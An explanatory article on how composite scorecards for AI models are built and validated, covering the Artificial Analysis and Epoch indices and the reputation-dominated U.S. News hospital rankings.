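# Composite scorecards for AI models: do they measure quality, reputation or human preference?

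## What is a composite scorecard, and what would make one valid?

A composite scorecard combines several test results into one rating of an AI model, though some scorecards print separate ratings side by side instead. Most of the tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Each result that enters the rating is called an indicator, and the combined number is called a composite index. Two examples are the Intelligence Index, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. The method is much older than language models. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites a review of more than 160 composite indicators, and most of its advice on comparing countries applies equally well to models.

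An invented example shows what the work involves. Three models take three benchmarks, each with its own scale.

| Model | Mathematics (% correct) | Coding (tasks finished, out of 400) | Factual errors (per 100 answers, fewer is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 100 | 6 |
| B | 40 | 300 | 7 |
| C | 42 | 200 | 26 |

Adding up the raw scores in each row, with errors subtracted, gives Model A 174, Model B 333 and Model C 216. Model C beats Model A, despite scoring barely half as high in mathematics and making more than four times as many errors, because coding scores are in the hundreds and dominate the total. The three benchmarks have equal nominal weight, which is the weight stated in the index, but coding has almost all the effective weight, which is the share of the final differences that a benchmark produces.

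### Building the index

The first of the ten steps in the OECD handbook is to define what the scorecard should measure, since "what is badly defined is likely to be badly measured". "Usefulness to office staff" is closer to a definition than "overall quality", and it raises doubt about whether the mathematics column belongs. The definition also determines what sort of data to include. An index of innovation performance should count new products but not research spending, because spending is an input. By the same reasoning, an index of how well a model works should leave out the computing power used to train it.

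Next the builder chooses indicators, which should cover all the important aspects of what the scorecard is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on language-model benchmarks, calls this content validity. Johnes (2018), in *University rankings*, reports the complaint that publishers pick measures because the data exist, not because they reflect excellence. Also, if two benchmarks measure the same thing, it gets the weight of both, so adding a second mathematics test to the example would raise mathematics from a third of the index to half. A high correlation between two indicators suggests this kind of overlap but does not prove it. In an index of e-business readiness, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website correlated at 0.88 in 2003, and the OECD handbook leaves open whether those are one aspect or two.

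Then the scores need a common scale. Two formulas are standard:

- Min-max: (score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)
- Z-score: (score − mean score) ÷ standard deviation

Min-max gives the worst model a 0 and the best a 1. The z-score is how many standard deviations a model's score is from the average, where the standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread. When a lower number is better, as with errors, the builder reverses the scale. In the table below, the middle columns show the min-max scores, and the last two show the equally weighted average under each formula.

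| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Factual errors | Min-max average | Z-score average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.18 | −0.69 |

With the same nine results and the same weights, Model A wins under min-max and Model B wins under z-scores. A z-score depends on the results of all the models, and because C's coding result is midway between A's and B's, the coding gap between A and B counts for a little more than under min-max. Both margins are small, and a sensible reader would treat A and B as tied.

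Under either formula, a model's score depends on which other models are included. Suppose a fourth model scores 100 in mathematics and falls between the others on everything else. Model A's min-max score in mathematics drops to 0.67 and its average to 0.56. Model B, whose average is still 0.65, moves ahead, though neither model has changed. For comparisons over time, the OECD handbook therefore calls for recalculating old scores whenever new data change the highest or lowest value. Outliers also distort scores under both formulas. The Environmental Sustainability Index dealt with them by resetting any value below the 2.5th percentile or above the 97.5th to that percentile.

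The builder must then choose weights, and no choice is neutral. Most composite indices weight every indicator equally, which the OECD handbook warns can disguise the lack of any basis for the weights. Equal weights still imply trade-offs between indicators. In the example, one fewer error per hundred answers counts as much as two percentage points in mathematics or ten coding tasks, though nobody decided that it should. A builder can instead derive weights from the correlations among indicators, but these weights only correct for overlap and do not reflect importance. Alternatively, each expert on a panel can distribute a budget of points, which works for up to ten or twelve indicators. A builder can test how much the ranking changes when the weights change. The arbitrariness of weights is the main reason some statisticians would publish the indicators without combining them.

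Scorecards usually combine indicators with a weighted average, which is compensatory, meaning that a high score on one indicator can make up for a low score on another. Model A, for example, comes last in coding but first in the min-max table. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, weakens this effect. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same ordinary average as two scores of 0.5, but their geometric mean is only 0.3. The OECD handbook considers both kinds of mean unsuitable when a high score on one indicator should never make up for a low score on another, and instead presents methods that use only the order of the models on each indicator. A simpler option is a gate, a minimum score that a model must reach whatever its other results.

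These calculations assume a full table, but real tables have missing scores. If Model A had no result for coding, its worst subject, averaging its other two scores would raise its composite from 0.67 to a perfect 1.00. Filling the gap with the mean of B's and C's coding scores would give 0.83. The OECD handbook deals with missing data before any scaling, and mainly distinguishes gaps that depend on the missing values themselves, as when rich households decline to state their income, from gaps that don't. No statistical test can establish that gaps depend on the missing values, and most methods for filling them assume that they don't. A developer that publishes only its flattering results breaks that assumption. If the assumption holds, filling each gap several times with different plausible values at least shows how uncertain the final score is.

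### Valid for what?

A carefully built scorecard can still produce a number that does not mean what its name suggests. Whether the number is valid depends on what someone wants to do with it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adopts measurement theorists' argument-based account, in which validity applies to how people interpret or use a score, not to the test itself. The evaluator first states the inference the score should support, then looks for evidence for it. In the example, a firm that wants a programming assistant and trusts the min-max index will pick Model A, the worst coder of the three. The same index might work quite well for choosing two models to examine more closely.

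The same thing happens in real university rankings. Johnes examined *The Complete University Guide*, a British ranking with ten indicators. The university in 53rd place came top for graduate prospects but near the bottom for student satisfaction. The university in 54th place was in the top five for spending on academic services but near the bottom for spending on facilities. A student who cares about one of these indicators learns very little from the two universities' adjacent ranks.

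In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) asked whether a developer choosing an AI model to run as an agent, that is, to act through software tools, could use one agent-safety score in place of another. They concluded that the developer could not, because three benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. This is evidence only against substituting one score for another, since the benchmarks test different behaviours and each may be a sound measure of the behaviour it tests.

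### Kinds of evidence

Much of the evidence on validity is agreement between rankings, usually measured by the Spearman rank correlation, ρ. It is 1 when two rankings have the same order, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. The formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ n(n² − 1), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. In the example, the models rank A, C, B in mathematics and A, B, C in factual accuracy, so ρ = 1 − 12 ÷ 24 = 0.5.

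A correlation calculated from only a few models is unreliable. Wang and colleagues at first found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety measures across seven models, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02.

**Construct validity** is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the quality it is named after. That quality, called the construct, cannot be measured directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts a model's mathematical ability with a person's height, which can be. A benchmark's name can mislead, as with the fairness benchmark DecodingTrust-Fair. The model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 from a list of attributes that includes race and gender, and its fairness score gets worse as its predictions differ between groups. But a model that knows more about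 actual inequality may well predict larger differences. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that this one correlated more strongly with tests of knowledge than with other tests of bias. A poor score may therefore reflect prejudice or knowledge, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone.

**Convergent validity** is agreement between measures of the same quality. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm, which scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, with a test made up of harmful requests worded to get around a model's safeguards. After adjusting for general knowledge, they found a correlation of +0.72 between the two across 19 models. The interval around that estimate is +0.17 to +0.97, so the agreement is probably real, but its strength is very uncertain. The result supports treating both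 tests as measures of compliance with harmful requests, but it doesn't support any wider claim about safety.

Benchmarks can also agree because they are scored in the same way. Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format, such as multiple choice or marking by another language model, predicted the correlation between two benchmarks better than a shared subject did.

A test has **discriminant validity** when its results are distinct from those of tests for other qualities. BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, has poor discriminant validity. A typical item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons poorly. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks,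 by 0.15 on average. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases.

How closely the indicators in an index should agree depends on the kind of index. Some builders want to infer a latent ability, an unobserved trait underlying the results, so they need indicators that rise and fall together. Others add up things that are separate by design. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, a health check for newborn babies that sums five distinct signs, which need not correlate. Double counting is mainly a concern for this second kind, so builders need to decide which kind they are making before they can tell whether a high correlation is desirable.

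**Criterion validity** is how well a score predicts a separately measured outcome that matters. For AI agents, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) defines the predictive form as how well a score predicts performance in real deployment. Such evidence is harder to get than another benchmark score. Wang and colleagues provide partial evidence. Across 20 models, they found a correlation of +0.60 between a combined score from MMLU and GPQA, two tests of academic knowledge, and success on 40 simulated retail tasks. Complaint records from a real shop would be better evidence.

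Reliability, which is separate from all of these, is defined by Livingston (2018) in *Test Reliability* as the consistency of scores across occasions, editions of a test, or raters. For a language model, testing it could mean running the same questions again, writing new ones, or changing the grader, and a score may be consistent under one of these changes but not another. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, stress that no single definition of a repeat is correct, so the evaluator has to choose one that suits the use. They also explain that consistent scores can still lack validity. If an arithmetic test demands strong reading, weak readers lose marks every time they take it. This bias lowers validity without changing reliability, and some ways of calculating reliability would even give a higher figure because of it.

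### Performance, preference and reputation

One systematic influence on scores comes from the people doing the rating. Suppose a model answers a question about tax. An accountant who knows the correct figure can mark the answer right or wrong, which measures performance. A reader who sees two answers without the models' names can choose the one they like better, and many such choices together produce a human-preference rating. Someone who has never used the model can still tell a survey that its maker is the best in the business, based on what they have heard.

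A reputation effect is a change in a rating caused by what the rater has heard about a model, when the model's performance stays the same. Researchers can test for it by showing raters the same answer under two different model names. Any consistent difference in the ratings comes from the names. Hiding the names removes that influence, but preference can still affect the ratings, because raters may like a fluent answer even when it is wrong.

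Quality, reputation and human preference are hard to separate in ordinary data. Correct answers tend to please people, and good models tend to earn good reputations, so a correlation among the three does not show which of them a rating tracks. Composite indices often mix them as well because, as the OECD handbook notes, builders who lack hard data turn to surveys. In *The Complete University Guide*, the student satisfaction indicator gave a noticeably different picture from the other nine indicators. Johnes finds this unsurprising, since it is the only one that records people's perceptions, and cites evidence that students' evaluations do not measure how effective the teaching was. An index of student satisfaction could still hardly do without the indicator, but an index of teaching quality would first need evidence that satisfied students are well taught.

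## How are the main capability indices calculated?

The two best-known capability indices combine test results differently. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index adds them up with fixed weights, while the Epoch Capabilities Index estimates a single underlying ability from them. Neither index includes surveys or users' votes, so a developer's reputation does not directly affect the score.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

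The current version, 5.0.1, has nine tests in four categories, and each category makes up 25% of the total. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives these weights and marking methods:

| Category | Test | Weight | Task | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | Office projects with thousands of source files | AI judges |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Workflows across simulated business apps | Automatic checks |
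| | GDP.pdf | 5% | Questions about long professional documents | AI judge |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Changes to real open-source software | Software tests and AI judge |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Technical jobs on a command line | Software tests |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% | Research tasks on a command line | Software tests |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Physics problems | Automatic checks |
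| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | Factual questions: 10% for accuracy, 5% for avoiding false answers | AI judge |
| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Very hard academic questions | AI judge |

Artificial Analysis multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. Since the categories count equally, the total is also the average of the four category scores. Raschka (2026), in *AA Intelligence Index*, gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scored 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in the general category. Those average to about 26, the published total. The total does not show that the model scored three times as high in knowledge work as in science, though part of that gap may come from harder science tests.

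The weights determine how much a developer gains from improving on each test. They were more uneven in version 4.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in June, than in version 5.0.1. The largest weight in version 4.1 was 20%, for a test of professional tasks called GDPval-AA v2, and the smallest was 4%, for avoiding false answers. A 10-point gain therefore added 2 points to the total on the first and 0.4 on the second. Claude Opus 4.8 then had 56 points and GPT-5.5 had 55, so 10 more points on GDPval-AA v2 would have put GPT-5.5 ahead, but 10 more points for avoiding false answers might not have. In version 5.0.1, a 10-point gain on a test adds between 0.5 and 1.5 points.

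In July 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that Opus 5's hallucination rate had risen to 50%, 14 points above that of Opus 4.8, because the model answered more often when it was uncertain. At a weight of 4%, the increase lowered its overall score by about 0.6 of a point. Opus 5 still came first with 61, five points ahead of Opus 4.8. A firm that cannot tolerate invented answers would need to check the component score or set its own pass/fail threshold.

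Some of the tests set conditions that a model must meet to get any credit for a task, but the total score has no such conditions. AutomationBench-AA scores a task zero if the model does something the task forbids, however much of the work it finished. FrontierCode scores a software change zero if it fails any essential check. A model can therefore lose all credit for one task and make up for it on others.

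Most of the tests produce percentages, which go straight into the average. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, a number calculated from head-to-head comparisons as in chess, and Artificial Analysis converts it to a score between 0 and 1:

score = (Elo − 500) ÷ 2000

Ratings below 500 count as 0 and ratings above 2500 count as 1. A lead of 100 Elo points adds 5 points to the test score and 0.75 points to the total. If the divisor were 1000, the same lead would add twice as much, so the conversion affects the test's effective weight even though the nominal weight stays at 15%. Unlike the min-max scaling described earlier, the fixed limits prevent a new model from shifting the scores of old ones. Artificial Analysis also freezes each model's Elo rating when it adds the model to the index.

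### The AI judges

Tests that use AI judges make up 60% of the index, but the judges have more discretion in some than in others. For AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, which together make up 25%, the judge compares each answer with a known correct one. For GDP.pdf, it checks the answer against written criteria without being shown which model wrote it. Software tests determine part of the FrontierCode result. The judges have the most discretion in AA-Briefcase. They apply pass-or-fail criteria, but they also compare two submissions and choose the one with the better analysis or the more professional presentation, which makes that part of the index a preference rating by AI models rather than people.

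Artificial Analysis uses judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for AA-Briefcase to reduce bias towards any one family of models. In the other four tests, which carry 45% of the weight, the only AI judge is an OpenAI model. Bias is less of a concern where there is an answer key, but the marking for FrontierCode and GDP.pdf would be worth repeating with another developer's model.

In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the judges for three tests that then carried 30% of the index's weight, which gives some idea of how much the judges matter. It also corrected a fourth test at the same time. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, although Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. The index as a whole was fairly robust to the change, but only five points had separated first place from fifth a month earlier, so 2.7 points could move a model several places.

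### New versions and old scores

Between the middle of June and the end of October 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped or revised every test in the index. One reason was saturation, where the best models score so high that a test no longer separates them. Another was that developers can train their models on published questions. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the science test GPQA Diamond as saturated and raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 20% to 40%. Version 5, released on 28 October, raised that share to 60%, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026).

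After each revision, new scores are no longer comparable with older ones. Claude Fable 5 had 64.9 points when Artificial Analysis (2026) announced its result on 9 June. It scored 60 a week later under version 4.1, and it scored 50 under version 4.3. The tests had become harder, and there is no evidence that the model had become worse.

A revision can also change the distances between models. IT之家 reported that the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download, grew from 3 points in version 4.3 to 12 in version 5. The report's explanation is that private questions removed an advantage gained by training for public ones. That is plausible, but version 5 also put more weight on long practical tasks, and open-weight models may simply be worse at those. The two totals cannot separate the explanations. (The open-weight model in question, Kimi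 K3.1 Pro, had not yet been released for download. Among those that had, the best was 26 points behind.)

Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 at its launch with 58 points, and Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first in November. Both results used the highest effort settings, which let a model work longer on each task. Opus 5.5 scored 23 points higher at its highest setting than at its lowest, while the average cost of a task rose from $0.98 to $10.04. A total score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the effort setting.

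Version 5 also re-scored only the newest models. Globaia could no longer use the index for its chart of AI progress since 2023 and switched to Epoch's. Artificial Analysis now has a separate Progress Index for comparing models released years apart, and IT之家 notes that the new index's design draws on Epoch's method.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the rankings, funded the work and two of its researchers took part, but Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index itself as an independent product. The method comes from item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' abilities and the difficulty of test items together. Schools use it to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch applies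 it to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Each model has a capability, which is the number Epoch publishes. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the capability at which a model should score 50%, and a slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

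Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML (slope 0.08) and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21). ARC-AGI separates models better within that range, but nearly all models outside it score close to 0% or 100% on ARC-AGI, so WeirdML is more useful for comparing models that are far apart.

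The formula also makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there are two benchmarks with a slope of 0.1 each, and three models with these results:

| Model | Easy benchmark (difficulty 120) | Hard benchmark (difficulty 150) | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 73% | not taken | 130 |
| Q | not taken | 50% | 150 |
| R | 88% | 27% | 140 |

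Rearranging the formula gives capability = difficulty + ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ slope. Model R was tested on both benchmarks, so its scores can be used to compare the other two models. Its 88% puts it 20 points above the difficulty of the easy benchmark, and its 27% puts it 10 points below the difficulty of the hard one, so the hard benchmark is 30 points more difficult. If the easy benchmark's difficulty is set at 120, the hard one's is 150, and the capabilities of P and Q can be calculated from their single scores. Averaging each model's available scores would give P 73%, R 57.5% and Q 50%, which ranks them in reverse order of capability.

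This works only if R is equally good at the subjects of both benchmarks. If R's developer had trained it heavily for the hard benchmark and it scored 50% there, the same arithmetic would make the hard benchmark only 20 points more difficult than the easy one. Q's capability would then drop from 150 to 140, although Q's own result was the same. With many connecting models, such errors partly cancel out, unless most developers specialise in the same subjects.

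The real calculation estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope at once. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings, and chose the values that came closest to reproducing those scores. Epoch has since switched to a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best fit. It publishes the average of that range and a 90% interval. To be included, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% are little help in estimating its capability.

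Missing results are less of a problem here than in a weighted average, but they still matter if developers publish only their best results. Epoch AI acknowledges this risk in its *FAQ* and reduces it by running some tests itself and using independent leaderboards. It also acknowledges that developers can raise a model's estimated capability by training it for particular benchmarks.

### Reading the scale

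The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 100 points to every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty would not change its predictions. Stretching the scale would not change them either, if the slopes shrank to match. Epoch therefore has to fix two points, as the Celsius scale does with the freezing and boiling points of water. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

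Benchmark scores make the distance between those two models easier to grasp. In data that Epoch AI published with an earlier version of the index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, a test of competition mathematics, and GPT-5 scored 87%. On the much harder FrontierMath, they scored 1% and 25%, respectively.

By November 2026, the best models were scoring well above GPT-5. On 11 November, *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. Six days later, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched that score.

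Small score differences between the top models are not very reliable. In July, Artificial Analysis scored Claude Opus 5 at 61, Claude Fable 5 at 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59. The Decoder reported that Epoch's index ranked them in the opposite order, with Sol first, Fable 5 at 161 and Opus 5 at 159. The indices use different tests, so they can reasonably disagree, but the margins are also narrow. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a 90% interval of 151.5 to 158.4, which is about seven points wide.

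A model's score can also shift slightly without any new test of that model, because every new result changes the estimates for the whole table. Artificial Analysis avoids this within a version, but its scores jump by large amounts between versions.

A point may not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Epoch's *FAQ* says that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* disputes this kind of claim, using the example of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that an AI model can complete at a given success rate. Time horizons have grown exponentially while Epoch's index has risen more linearly, yet both could describe the same progress on different vertical axes. This objection doesn't affect the order of the models, but it does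 affect claims about speed, such as Epoch's finding that progress in the best score accelerated by 90% in April 2024.

### Is one number justified?

Combining benchmarks into a single number makes sense if models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, and on the whole they do. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (The analysis on the same page gives the number of benchmarks as 15 and swaps the last two figures, apparently by mistake.) The difference is small either way, so a model's rank on a mathematics test predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

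The index correlates even more strongly with individual benchmarks, with a median of 0.90, but this is weak evidence because the index is calculated from those benchmarks. At the low end, one benchmark had a correlation of only 0.46.

Even the 0.73 correlation needs some caution, because some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common and the models come from different years. Almost any test will rank a model from 2019 below one from 2025, so a long time span produces high correlations by itself. Epoch points out that benchmarks covering only recent models might disagree more, so the correlation could be considerably lower for someone choosing between this month's releases.

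Ho and colleagues tested the index against an outside measure, METR's time horizon. They fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60% of the models, then used it to predict the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation. GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath reached 97%, but with only about ten models. Combining benchmarks therefore gives more information than a typical single benchmark, although some of the agreement must come from newer models doing better on both measures.

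Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for differences between models that a single number leaves out. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component accounted for about half the variation and gave the most important benchmarks positive weights of similar size, so it looks like general capability. The second accounted for much less and was only borderline distinguishable from chance. Models scored high on it if they were good at carrying out long tasks with software tools but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness".

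One component accounts for half the variation, which is a lot, but the rest may not all be noise. The analysis also filled gaps in the data with the scores of similar models, which may have made the pattern look more regular than it is.

Epoch considers two possible explanations for why benchmark scores correlate. One is that a single underlying ability makes models better at everything. The other is that the abilities are unrelated, but developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases, but only a single underlying ability would carry over to a task that no developer has worked on. The Claudiness component is slight evidence for unrelated abilities, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and that did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

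Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern by comparing actual scores with those their formula predicted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. They acknowledge that one number cannot fully capture a model's capabilities, but defend using one as the simplest approach to try first.

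In the formula, expected scores rise with capability on every benchmark, so a test-taker expected to beat another on one benchmark is expected to beat it on all of them. The formula therefore cannot reproduce how people and many AI models compare. Most people find the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI easy but do little better than chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models do well on GPQA and poorly on ARC-AGI.

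A 2026 extension of Epoch's model deals with this by estimating four abilities for each test-taker. It includes nine groups of people, from the average person to committees of experts. Each benchmark has its own weights for the four abilities, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The researchers named the abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most:

- fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles)
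- scientific knowledge and reasoning
- agentic capabilities (long practical tasks)
- legacy question answering (older tests that are now mostly too easy)

The best AI models of summer 2026 scored above every group of people on scientific knowledge and reasoning. They had just about reached the level of a skilled generalist on agentic capabilities, and they scored above the average person but below experts on fluid intelligence. The extended statistical model also predicted withheld scores much better than a model with a single ability did, though part of that advantage may come from the human results, which one scale cannot fit.

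The four abilities are less certain than this suggests. Only 6% of the table had data, and without further assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of abilities. The researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those four the best models were still below the average person on fluid intelligence. Using more dimensions describes the models more accurately but requires far more data than anyone has collected.

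Because scores on different benchmarks share a strong common factor, an index can rank models roughly. A model that is 20 points ahead on Epoch's index will probably be better at a task that nobody has tested. Between models with similar totals, skills that the common factor doesn't capture can easily decide which is better for a given job. In Epoch's earlier data, Falcon-40B and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B had almost the same capability score, 104.4 and 104.2, but on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Falcon scored 25% and Qwen 66%. Specialists can also beat models that are far ahead of them overall. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the leader when version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index came out, but it had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

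*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) takes the objection further, arguing that aggregate scores depend on the choice of benchmark as well as on the system, and so do not really show what a system can or cannot do. One alternative is to report a profile, as *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* does with 18 separate scales. Both index publishers have taken a smaller step in the same direction. Epoch has separate indices for software engineering and mathematics, and Artificial Analysis has them for fields such as law, medicine and finance.

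Artificial Analysis weights the skills in its field indices by how often each comes up in the relevant occupations, which has a clearer justification than weighting them equally. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reported that Claude Fable 5 led in every field when these indices came out, as we would expect if a strong common factor underlay the scores. Further down, the order changed considerably from one field to the next. A lawyer and an engineer who could both afford the best model would have picked the same one, but they would have needed the separate rankings to choose a cheaper one.

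## When did composite rankings in other fields turn out to measure reputation?

The best-documented case is the hospital rankings of the American magazine *U.S. News & World Report*. When they began in 1990, they depended entirely on a survey that asked specialists which hospitals were best. U.S. News later added other data, and by 2009 its index gave roughly equal weight to structure, outcomes and process. Structure covered resources such as nurses and equipment, and outcomes covered mainly death rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Process covered how a hospital delivers care. No national data on this existed, so U.S. News used the survey instead.

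Sehgal (2010), in *The role of reputation in U.S. News & World Report's rankings*, tested how much the reputation survey affected the hospital rankings, where it had a third of the nominal weight. He re-ranked the top 50 hospitals in each of 12 specialties by survey score alone and compared the result with the published order. The top hospital was the same in every specialty. On average the two rankings agreed 97% of the time for the top five hospitals, 91% for the top ten and 89% for the top twenty, so the survey nearly determined the order at the top. The survey scores had almost no relationship with the objective measures that made up the other two thirds of the weight. The average squared rank correlation was 0.03, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.17.

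The low correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes only from hospitals that made the list. Suppose a hospital needs 100 points to get in. One with 80 points for reputation needs only 20 for quality, while one with 20 for reputation needs 80. Near the cut-off, hospitals with better reputations will then have lower quality, even if the two are positively correlated nationwide. Sehgal limits his findings to the order within the top 50, but he also drew a random sample of 100 from the 1,859 eligible unranked hospitals. According to Benjamin's summary in a respiratory care trade magazine, specialists had hardly named these hospitals, although many had high objective scores.

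This is because the survey let each specialist name up to five hospitals anywhere in the country, so most of the votes went to a few famous ones. In the 2013 cancer ranking, 68% of specialists named the leading hospital, but only 4% named the median hospital in the top 50.

### Nominal and effective weight

Sehgal explains that reputation scores varied far more among the top 50 than the objective measures did, in a passage of the study quoted in *Reputation versus quality* (2010) on the blog Running a Hospital. Reputation therefore dominated, just as coding dominated the raw totals of the three invented models earlier.

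An invented index shows the size of the effect. It has two uncorrelated indicators, reputation and objective quality, each with a nominal weight of 50%. Reputation has a standard deviation of 20 points and quality has one of 5. For uncorrelated indicators, the variance of the index (its squared standard deviation) is the sum of the parts:

(0.5 × 20)² + (0.5 × 5)² = 100 + 6.25 = 106.25

Reputation accounts for 100 of the index's variance of 106.25, or 94%. An indicator's correlation with the index is its weight times its standard deviation, divided by the index's standard deviation, which here is 10.3. The table compares the raw index with one built from z-scores, which give both indicators a standard deviation of 1.

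| | Raw scores | Standardised scores |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation's share of the variance | 94% | 50% |
| Correlation of the index with reputation | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Correlation of the index with quality | 0.24 | 0.71 |

Without standardising, the builder would have to give reputation a weight of 20% and quality 80% to make them count equally.

When indicators are correlated, the index's variance can't be split cleanly between them. If reputation and quality correlated at 0.5, the raw index would correlate at 0.65 with quality, mostly because of quality's correlation with reputation. A strong correlation between an index and its quality indicator therefore doesn't prove that the quality indicator contributes much to the index.

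Standardising also fails for the hospital rankings. RTI International's methodology report for the 2013–14 rankings (2013) implies that RTI, the contractor that compiles them, was already standardising scores when reputation dominated the 2009 edition. This is probably because reputation scores are skewed. Suppose specialists never name 980 of 1,000 hospitals and name each of the other 20 half the time. The standard deviation across all 1,000 is 7 percentage points, so each famous hospital is 7 standard deviations above the average. On a measure with a bell-shaped distribution, the best of 1,000 hospitals would be only about 3 above. Standardising gives the two measures the same spread across all hospitals, but their spreads still differ greatly among the leading hospitals, which are the ones readers compare.

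Data from Prasad and Goldstein (2014), in *US News and World Report Cancer Hospital Rankings*, make it possible to estimate effective weights in a real ranking. They fitted a straight-line formula to the final scores of the top 50 cancer hospitals in 2013, which ran from 53 to 100. Multiplying each coefficient in that formula by the range of the indicator gives the number of points that the indicator could make between two hospitals on the list:

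| Indicator | Between the lowest and the highest hospital | Across the middle half of hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | 39.6 | 2.9 |
| Patient safety | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Nurse staffing | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| Survival | 5.0 | 2.5 |

Reputation counted far more than anything else at the extremes, but about as much as safety or survival in the middle. These figures are rough, and 2.9 is probably too low, because the real formula used the logarithm of reputation, which gives low reputation scores more credit than a linear scale would.

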